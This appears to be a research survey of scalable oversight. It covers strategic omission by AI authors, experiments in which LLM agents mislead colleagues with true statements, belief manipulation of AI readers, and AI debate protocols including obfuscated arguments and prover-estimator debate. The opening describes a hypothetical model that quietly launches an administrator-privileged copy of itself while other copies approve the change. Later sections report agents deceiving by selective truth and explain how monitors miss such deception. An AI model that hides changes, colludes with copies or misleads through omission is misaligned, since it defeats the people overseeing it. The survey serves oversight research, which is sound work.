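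The second memo gives the example of an employee who tells a model to fix the issues in a codebase. The model includes a change that quietly launches a copy of itself with administrator access, so that it can make changes faster than people can approve them. Other copies review the change and approve it because the access would be useful to them too. The model could carry out this plan while describing the genuine fixes accurately.

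The memos contain arguments but no experiments. The author eventually published them, commenting that this kind of analysis now seemed much less useful than before, but that strategic omission was still one of the main things to look for when testing models for misalignment.

### Agents that mislead without a false claim

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, tested what AI agents do when they shouldn't reveal the true reason for a choice. In a simulated company, agents use Slack to arrange the week's work for four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must each take a different task, and one task means working with Bob. Private messages show that both women avoid him because he has harassed them. Each woman's agent has instructions to handle the staffing without revealing anything she has shared in private. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for "the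 actual obstacle".

The researchers also planted messages showing that Alice and Carol are poorly prepared for the task without Bob. If an agent says that Alice is especially well suited to it, the claim is false and contradicts the agent's own information. An agent can stay honest by declining to give a reason or by accepting the task with Bob.

Seven open-weight models produced 140 agents, of which 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these 135, 41 made at least one false claim. Another 66 made no specific false claim but misled their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as their real reason. One approach was to admit that Alice was unprepared and describe the task as a chance for her to learn. The other 28 did not deceive anyone. A monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed 66 of the 107 agents that misled their colleagues.

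Of the 41 agents that made false claims, only 8 invented something outright. The rest usually started from something true, such as real earlier work, and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted.

A separate experiment shows more clearly that the agents were selecting truths to suit a purpose. Alice has a reason to avoid Bob. A colleague named George asks whether she is free at 4 p.m., and soon afterwards Bob proposes a meeting at the same time, the only time he is free. Alice's agent can accept George's request and then truthfully tell Bob that she is booked. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs, while Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each used it in at most 2. When the researchers removed Alice's reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to move instead. Her calendar was the same in both versions, but the agents treated the booking as fixed only when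 that helped her avoid Bob. A similar comparison could test for strategic omission by asking a model to summarize the same code with and without a reason to hide part of it.

Good behavior in one setting did not reliably predict good behavior in the other. In the main experiment, 11 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 agents made no deceptive statements, whereas every Kimi K3 agent made at least one. The experiment with George had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

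Confidentiality instructions made agents less likely to reveal the wish to avoid Bob, but more likely to mislead someone. With no such instruction, 71% of the 140 agents revealed the wish and 38% misled nobody. Those shares fell to 29% and 20% with the standard instruction, and to 1% and 21% with a stronger one. In a test with 100 agents, adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" made little difference. With that instruction, 30 agents made false claims and 34 misdirected, compared with 28 and 38 without it. In their private reasoning, about half of the misdirecting agents noticed a problem and then argued it away, often concluding that they were being honest because they had said nothing false.

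The agents made a related mistake about secrecy. Before posting a message, they tended to check whether it named Bob or an incident and to overlook what a colleague could infer from it. Some then wrote that "the pairing" was the problem, which gave the secret away.

These results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. Many people would also want an agent to protect Alice's secret, so the results don't show that these models would hide a leak from their own users. They do show that models can mislead with true statements when nobody has told them to, and that common ways of counting deception would miss it. The customer-service benchmark described earlier counts a lie only when a judge can quote a false claim from the transcript, so it would count none of the 66 agents as lying. The benchmark does separately analyze conversations in which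 the agent never mentions the remedy the customer is owed.

### What readers infer from true fragments

Selecting true statements misleads readers only if they draw the wrong conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens to AI readers, which increasingly summarize news and social media for people. Their method borrows from film editing, where viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the shots around it.

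The researchers took 1,090 Twitter rumors about six public events. For each rumor, one model selected truthful material about the event, a second arranged it into a sequence of posts, and a third checked the posts against the source records and requested revisions. The posts never presented the rumor as an established fact. An AI reader first interpreted the posts without knowing the rumor, and afterwards judged whether they supported it.

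Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The reader concluded that he was the first victim, though neither fact establishes this. In another case, the reader took a count of 13 people at a siege in Sydney to be the number of hostages.

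Much of the effect came from the arrangement of the posts. For the rumors about *Charlie Hebdo*, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure and 27% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. In a separate test with six models, deleting the most influential post reversed the reader's verdict in only about 16% of the misleading sequences, so the conclusion rarely depended on one post that a reviewer could find and remove. Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem. Five readers deciding by majority vote still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that saw the original posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

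These figures measure whether a model accepted a claim that the posts did not establish, though the claim may be true. All the readers were AI models. The manager in the customer-data example misses a connection that exists, whereas these models made connections that the evidence didn't support. In both cases every sentence is true, and the reader makes the mistake when connecting them.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that raises an alarm when a sequence of posts strongly promotes a claim that no single post would establish. It flagged 91% of the misleading sequences and 4% of ordinary reports about the same events, and models that received its assessment judged claims more accurately. But when the researchers used the same procedure to promote claims that weren't rumors, the monitor found a post establishing the claim only 39% of the time.

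The monitor doesn't check whether several posts together establish a claim. If it were applied to the two module descriptions, it would find no single sentence establishing that customer data leaves the company, so it would treat that true and important conclusion as unsupported.

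## The case that some flaws cannot be located: obfuscated arguments

In the examples so far, anyone who opened the right one or two files would have seen the problem, but the summaries gave readers no reason to open them. A second AI system that had read the code could tell the manager where to look, and researchers have proposed overseeing AI systems in roughly this way. When they tried the method with human players, they found that some arguments had flaws that nobody could locate, not even the person making the argument.

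### One path through a tree of arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

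Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, even though the debate never got to the beaches or the weather. All the points and counterpoints about the question form a tree too large to show to a person, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters make the best move available at each turn, because the judge assumes that a debater who lets a point stand could not refute it.

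The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to show whether this holds in a given setting.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One model submits a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing what it does. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company's servers run another version. The judge can now settle the matter by looking up a version number, without having read the code, because a reviewer who knows the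 code chose where to drill down.

### How far a judge could reach in theory

Computer scientists group problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square. For problems in NP, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a board game under perfect play is in PSPACE if the number of moves has a polynomial limit.

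Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. This judge can settle questions in P on its own, and questions in NP if one AI system gives it a proof. Each further round of debate expands the set of questions it can settle. They showed that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE.

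One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to some very large number. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a range of about a trillion numbers, 40 rounds lead to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some subtraction and one test instead of a trillion tests.

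This works only if Bob knows at every step which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could do the counting themselves, and called the result an analogy. They did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer that a person could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on oversight should center on learning.

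### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes games in which people who knew some physics debated the answers to physics problems and crowd workers judged them. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them. One problem asked how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string.

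The debaters looked for ways to win with a wrong answer, and when they found one, the researchers changed the rules. The new rules dealt with evasive replies, ambiguous wording and true but misleading claims. Even after all these changes, a dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument in which a few steps were false and neither debater knew which ones. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the most she could say against any particular step was that it had a small chance of being false.

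Barnes and Christiano drew several of these arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to its sub-questions are together supposed to establish the node's own dishonest answer. Since the conclusion is wrong, the tree must contain a flaw. Either some dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one, or some set of sub-answers doesn't support the answer above it. They found no easy way to locate the flaw without looking at every node. At the early branches, they couldn't even tell which half of the tree contained it.

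Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of the trees for two honest arguments. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it drawn. At the ends of its branches, where the judge would have to decide, the two sides hardly disagreed. The largest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence in the same claim. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of her own view, which they considered probably unreasonable. The other tree had more than 20 nodes but had reached only one such end point.

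The experimental evidence is thin. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can make obfuscated arguments. They had come up with several, "eyeballed them", and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. In reply to a commenter's question, the team said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the finding more strongly. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and they take that as a sign that debates are likely to end up there in some settings. The physics debates are too few and too informal to show how often this would happen, or whether AI systems trained to win debates would discover the strategy. Barnes and Christiano's reasons why a judge could not detect it are more persuasive than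 the experiments.

### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding them.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test showing that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none. He picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could factor RSA-2048. If she objects that his argument contains a mistake she can't find, he can say the same about her proof.

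Barnes and Christiano use this example because it is simple, but they don't believe it would make a debate fail. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in her proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat her opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for her, without treating her failure to locate his false claim as evidence for him. In the physics debates, the honest side had no comparably clear explanation. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

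A judge of such an argument sees a long chain of claims. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the conclusion, and the other says it is too high. Every step she checks is correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step is also correct if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. One is that nobody came to believe an obfuscated argument's conclusion because of the argument itself, but honest experts also often reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a different, step-by-step case for a layperson. Another is that obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can invalidate them, but the honest arguments about icebergs had the same weakness.

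A commenter under the post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether her opponent's argument was of this type. The reply was that her reasons might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but she can't easily prove this to a judge without that experience. Barnes gave Filan a similar example. She might find an argument about mechanics "a bit fishy" because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

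The judge therefore has no good rule. If she accepts long arguments whenever nobody can name a flaw, dishonest debaters will win with obfuscated ones. If she rejects them, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that constantly produces draws is unusable.

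### From PSPACE to MA

In the prime-counting game, a Bob with ordinary computing power might have good reason to think Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half of the range contains the error. If exactly one half is wrong at each step and he has to guess, his chance of reaching the false claim after 40 rounds is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. So he will almost certainly lead the judge to a number that Alice reported truthfully.

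Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur a written proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is much like NP, except that Arthur may use random numbers and accepts a small risk of error. The proof has to be short enough for someone to write down. The original hope was that a 40-round debate could let the judge trust an argument with a trillion steps. With limited debaters, the judge has no such guarantee, even if each step would be easy to check.

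One commenter proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. According to the reply, this works and is close to how people would run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for software, the model that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For the 10,000 files, this documentation would be much longer than the code, which the manager already had no time to read.

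The restriction also rules out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. AI systems have the same difficulty when they rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout their training. To justify the rule in a debate, Barnes told Filan, a model would have to show how well the rule did on all that training data, which the model will not have retained.

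### What random checks can find

If no debater can point to the flaw, the judge can still check steps at random. Barnes and Christiano say she can trust an argument when random checks would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions don't rest on arguments like that.

Suppose an argument has $N$ steps, $f$ of them are flawed, and the judge makes $k$ random checks. Her chance of finding at least one flaw is approximately

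$$1-\left(1-\frac fN\right)^k.$$

If she checks 100 of 10,000 steps, she finds a single flaw about 1% of the time. If there are 100 flaws, she finds at least one about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding a flaw, she would need about 300 checks if there are 100 flaws, but 9,500 if there is only one.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the manager puts the chance of a leak at 5%, and a leak would involve one file in 10,000, then opening 100 random files and finding nothing lowers her estimate only to 4.95%.

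The number of false steps needed to make a conclusion wrong depends on how the conclusion uses them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing social science research that claims a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If the agent reports that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption when there is no majority, it must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supporting. A single random check of the listed papers then has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing it, and ten checks have a 94% chance. But if the agent reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a checker might have to read all 50 to find it. One false part is also enough to defeat a conclusion that needs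 all of its parts to be true.

The chance of finding a flaw shrinks with each layer. In the pyramid of summaries over 10,000 files, suppose that a claim on the top page is true only if all ten summaries below it are true, and so on down through four layers. If a single file is at fault, a random path from the top page reaches it with probability (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000. If each step instead had a 1 in 4 chance of following a false claim, as with the two-thirds majority, the probability would be one in 256.

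Li and colleagues also prove that cleverer checking can't do much better if the checker can learn which items are true only by asking the human judge about them one at a time. By their formula, a checker needs at least 9,000 such questions to reach the right verdict on the fragile pyramid at least 95% of the time, even if an honest assistant who can see the whole pyramid helps choose them. At that point a debate saves almost nothing. Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone who can run so many checks could have the debaters write out their full arguments and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over every step.

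### Questions the model cannot answer

In a related proposal called amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result so that it can handle somewhat harder questions in the next round. The method for summarizing novels described earlier has a similar structure. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they expected the two to have similar strengths in theory.

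Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but it can fail in the same way. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post explains that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Take a large number that is the product of two primes. If a person splits the question "Is this number prime?" into the steps of a standard test, the model can carry out each step, and the combined answer is correct. Suppose the person instead divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 10,000 ranges that seem equally likely, and asks whether the factor is in each one. The model can't factor the number, so its best guess for every range is no. It is right about 9,999 of the ranges, but its answers together imply, falsely, that the number is prime.

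According to the same reply, people can't always tell a tree like this from one with a good decomposition and the right answer unless they unpack the whole tree. An AI system that divides a codebase for review also decides which questions the reviewers will answer. If it breaks "Is this release secure?" into questions that no model can answer reliably, the manager may receive a page of plausible guesses presented as findings. A system with limited abilities could do this unintentionally by splitting the work poorly.

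### Hidden flaws and omitted facts

Suppose the release page includes the claim that the new billing code charges every customer exactly what the old code did. The claim depends on 10,000 statements further down, one for each file, that the file still behaves as before. A second AI system doubts the claim because rewrites of this size usually break something, but it can't say which file is at fault. The manager can't tell from this doubt whether the release is faulty, because she would hear the same doubt about a release with nothing wrong with it. The judge in the physics debates had the same problem.

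Layers of summaries make this worse because small doubts get dropped from one layer to the next. If each of the 10,000 statements is 99.99% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that they are all true is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An author that reports each statement as simply true will produce a page that sounds certain, despite a chance of about 63% that at least one statement is false. If a billing error would cost as much as the leak, the manager should approve only when the chance of a billing error is below one in six. Each statement's chance of being false would then have to be below about 1 in 55,000. Nobody reading the summary of a single file would notice the difference between that and 1 in 10,000.

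In this case, the page hides how uncertain its author should be. It doesn't hide the flaw, because the manager would probably miss that even if she read every file. An honest author could at least state the uncertainty, but the manager still wouldn't know where to look.

Software can also be tested in a way that the physics arguments could not. The manager can have someone run the old and new billing code on last month's invoices and compare the results. One mismatch is enough to hold the release, even if nobody knows which file caused it. The comparison helps only if the error shows up in the test, and a security hole that opens only for one unusual input could easily be missed.

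The leak in the crash reports, by contrast, can be located. If one file adds customers' email addresses to the reports, a critic that has read the file can name it, and the manager can open it and check. That one check confirms a leak that 100 random checks would have had only a 1% chance of finding. The critic may have to read all 10,000 files, but its work grows only in proportion to their number and doesn't require solving an intractable problem. The limit that Li and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because the critic already knows which statement is false or which fact is missing.

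Early experiments on debate mostly tested this easier case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their reading-comprehension task, in which the judge could see only short, verified quotations from a text the debaters had read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared two opposing debaters with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can quote the missing passage. But success on such a task is little evidence that debate would work when neither side can find the flaw.

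Some cases fall between the two. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models questions on which the honest debater must reveal many facts to prove her answer, while her opponent only has to avoid revealing them. It also describes misleading arguments that the honest debater can refute, but only at greater length than the judge has patience for. For example, a release might contain 2,000 small changes that together slow the product down. A critic could list them all, but the manager would not think any single one worth delaying the release for.

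A fact spread over several files can also be hard to find, since 10,000 files have about 167 billion possible groups of three. A critic that follows customer data from file to file doesn't have to try every combination. It will have more trouble if the problem involves many files and there is nothing similar to follow between them, and in the worst case it can say only that something seems wrong.

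A misaligned author that leaves out a leak knows where the leak is, so questioning the author or examining its internal states might reveal the file. An author that makes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, so these methods could reveal at most that it doubts its own conclusion.

The problem therefore does not apply to most of the concealment described in earlier sections. When a page leaves out a fact, makes a claim that a file contradicts, or divides a leak between two modules, a critic that has found the relevant files can show them to the manager. The problem does apply when a page makes a claim about the whole system that any one of a great many parts could make false, and no practical test would expose the error. For example, a page might say that the code has no security holes, or that 10,000 pieces of research by earlier AI agents show that a new agent is safe to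 deploy. If critics raise no specific objection to such a claim, the manager has learned very little about whether it is true.

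## The case for having rival AI systems challenge the summary

The manager is unlikely to find the leak in the crash reports by herself, but she would recognize it at once if someone showed her the right lines of code. Proposals to have a second AI system challenge a summary rely on this difference, because the second system searches for problems and the reader only has to judge what it finds.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of AI debate, gives an example from politics. Robert Moses held no elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State, and a few key phrases in them gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed these laws had the full text but didn't realize how much power it gave him. The post suggests involving an equally skilled opponent of Moses in the drafting. Legislators who could never have found the phrases themselves might well have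 understood them if an opponent had quoted them and explained what they did.

### When competition brings out the facts

According to the unraveling argument, a skeptical reader can learn everything from a single author that can't lie, provided she knows what it could have disclosed. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked what competition adds when several parties try to influence a decision with verifiable information. If the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what each party wants, she may not need competition. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Only the first condition could apply to the manager, who is deciding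 for the company and its customers.

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the result in a form that is easier to apply: whatever the facts are, at least one party must want them known. The author wants the manager to know if the release is clean, so somebody else must want her to know if it leaks. Two AI systems from competing companies would not meet this condition if both were rewarded when the release shipped, because neither would have an incentive to tell her about a leak.

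A rival AI helps most when the author's summary shapes which questions the reader asks. The manager never thought to ask whether customer records leave the company, because the author had filed the cache under performance and the sync under integrations. A rival can raise that question for her, and it can ignore the author's headings and present the two files side by side.

The result depends on the information being verifiable. A file and a line number are easy to check. If the rival reports only that the release "feels risky" and the author disagrees, the manager has two conflicting opinions and no way to choose between them.

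### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models both to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

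In the main experiment, people received a passage of up to 3,840 tokens and a summary of it, and wrote down every flaw they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries. Human writers wrote the rest, doing the task honestly for some and deliberately including a flaw that would be hard to detect in others.

People found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, and people's criticisms of omissions increased the most. People criticized 78% of the model-written summaries with help, up from 54% without it, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

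These increases could have come from people accepting bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to check whether readers had found them. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, each give or take about 5 points. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it.

The help made a difference, but readers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws in texts only a few pages long. If the manager caught leaks at these rates and approved every other release, her decisions would be worth about 7.7 on average without help and 8.1 with it, compared with 7 if she caught none.

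Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell whether a summary was flawed with its ability to state the flaw. They trained the same model on both tasks, so it should have been able to use what it recognized in one task when doing the other. Their measurements suggested that models did not state all the flaws they could detect. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting and stating flaws shrank as models grew. A critic with this gap might rate the release page as probably incomplete without being able to name a file.

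### Two rules for misleading truths

A rival can disprove a false statement, but the page about caching and nightly updates contains none. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem in their physics debates. Each side stated several claims, and the debate then continued on one of them. A dishonest debater could mislead with a set of claims that were each true, which left the honest debater no false claim to pick.

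The proposed solution, meta-debate, adds a question to every round: which answer is better, given the claims made so far? The honest debater can continue the debate on that question instead of on a claim. Suppose the summary's author argues for approving the release because pages load faster and the analytics partner now receives nightly updates. The rival can accept both claims but dispute that they justify approval, then show that the cache holds customer records and that the updates send the partner a copy of it.

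The second rule, cross-examination, deals with ambiguity. A debater can say something vague early on and later give it whatever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, the software saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no record of what came next in the debate.

Suppose the author writes that crash reports contain "only diagnostic data". If the rival objects that the reports include email addresses, the author can reply that these are diagnostic because engineers use them to contact affected customers. Under the rule, the rival asks the saved copy whether diagnostic data includes anything that identifies a customer. If the copy answers yes, the manager learns about the leak. If it answers no, the rival can quote that answer next to the file. The author must either settle every detail in advance, which gives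 the rival specific claims to challenge, or risk contradicting itself.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and Christiano suggested that human debates bring in a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the statement in question. They also extended the theoretical result, showing that with cross-examination, a debate between debaters with unlimited computing power could settle problems in NEXP, a class whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs.

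Meta-debate and cross-examination don't give the rival information it lacks. Meta-debate lets the rival introduce the missing fact, but the rival must find it first. Cross-examination works best when there is a statement to ask about, and a page that never mentions crash reports contains no statement about them. The rival could ask a saved copy more generally whether customer data leaves the company, but a copy practicing strategic omission could answer that it doesn't know.

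Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater says 98%, and her opponent says 99.99%. If whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the opponent wins 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters by how strongly each outcome favored one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, the opponent gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. A rule like this would discourage authors from dropping small doubts from their summaries.

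### One challenge to a written argument

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a simpler protocol called doubly-efficient debate. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains it, one AI system writes out how it reached its answer, in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other system points to one step it says is wrong. A person judges that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

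The post's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer has to decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. Checking all those decisions would take many hours of expert time. In the debate, the rival disputes one decision, and a person looks only at that study.

The number of human judgments stays the same no matter how long the argument is. The honest system needs only slightly more computation than the task, even if its opponent uses far more. But one side has to write out the whole argument, which is impractical for 10,000 files. If it writes larger steps and expands only the disputed one, the obfuscated-arguments problem returns.

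The post outlines a possible defense, in which the rival gives its opponent a related problem whose answer the rival already knows, to test whether the opponent can solve problems of that kind at all. For a codebase, the rival might hide a leak in a copy of the code and see whether the opponent's method finds it. The post describes cases where this approach works and others where it fails.

### Prover-estimator debate

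The rival has an easier task in prover-estimator debate, where it only has to estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be wrong. This would suit a critic that is better at detecting flaws than at stating them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the system that defends an answer the prover and its opponent the estimator. For a release page, the author would be the prover and the rival the estimator.

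The prover first says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
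4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim.

In the last round, a person settles the remaining subclaim. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator's probability was and whether the prover correctly said which way it was off. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that misstates its probabilities early will lose more later than it gained.

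In earlier versions of debate, the rival chose which subclaim to examine further. In prover-estimator debate, the author, called the prover, makes that choice. The prover gains from choosing a subclaim only if it can tell that the estimator's probability for that subclaim is wrong, which helps protect against an author that would use the choice to steer its readers.

### A summary split into three

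Suppose the page claims that no customer data leaves the company. The prover splits this into three subclaims: the crash reports contain no customer data, the nightly sync sends only totals, and no other code sends customer data out. The claim is true only if all three are. The third is needed to cover the rest of the code. In practice it would take many more rounds, but assume that a person can settle any of the three by investigating it.

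In the first case, exactly one subclaim is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 2/3. The prover insists that the claim is true, picks a subclaim, and says that 2/3 is too low. It gains 1/3 if the subclaim is true and loses 2/3 if it is false. Its average gain is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac13-\frac13\cdot\frac23=0.$$

Saying "too high" gives the same average. Under the older rules, the rival would have had to identify the false subclaim, and a guess would have been wrong two times out of three.

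In the second case, all three subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the same figures as in the first case to block the release. The prover picks any subclaim and says that 2/3 is too low. A person confirms the subclaim, and the prover gains 1/3 for certain. A prover can profit from these figures only if it knows the answers.

In the third case, the crash reports do contain email addresses. The prover knows this but the estimator doesn't, so the estimator gives the first subclaim a 98% probability. If the prover says this is too high and a person opens the file, the prover gains 0.98. The rules therefore reward an author for exposing its own leak. A misaligned author might still hide the leak if it cared more about the release than about its score.

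### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split $\rho$-stable if the answer to the claim is then wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the example, $\rho$ is 3, because an error in any of three subclaims could overturn the claim.

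Their theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of times the debate splits a claim. A prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims, and whose splits are $\rho$-stable, can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

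Giving the estimator more computation makes the margin $\eta$ smaller, and the estimator doesn't need vastly more than the prover uses. With $\rho=3$ and $d=1$, an honest and informed prover can earn at least 1/9, while a prover that is right about only 60% of such claims can average at most 1/15 plus $\eta$. Training that rewards higher payoffs should therefore favor correct answers.

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version instead uses each subclaim's probability by itself.

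A stable split matters for protecting true claims, because the estimator can defend itself against a false claim whether or not the split is stable. Suppose the prover splits a true claim into 1,000 necessary subclaims. A dishonest estimator can assert that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. The honest prover picks one, shows that it is true, and gains only 0.001, far less than the 1/9 it could expect with three subclaims.

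An estimator would give the same figures for a false claim with one hidden flaw. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects both claims. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety. The manager would hold back some releases that were fine, but the author could not expect to gain from an obfuscated argument.

They suggest that code could meet the condition if the prover supplied many tests. Even if the estimator were slightly uncertain about each test, the tests together could make it likely that the code works. This approach suits a claim about typical behavior better than a claim that none of 10,000 files leaks.

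The size of the estimator in the theorem also depends on $q$, the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a pyramid that groups summaries in tens, though a real estimator might work at a much smaller size.

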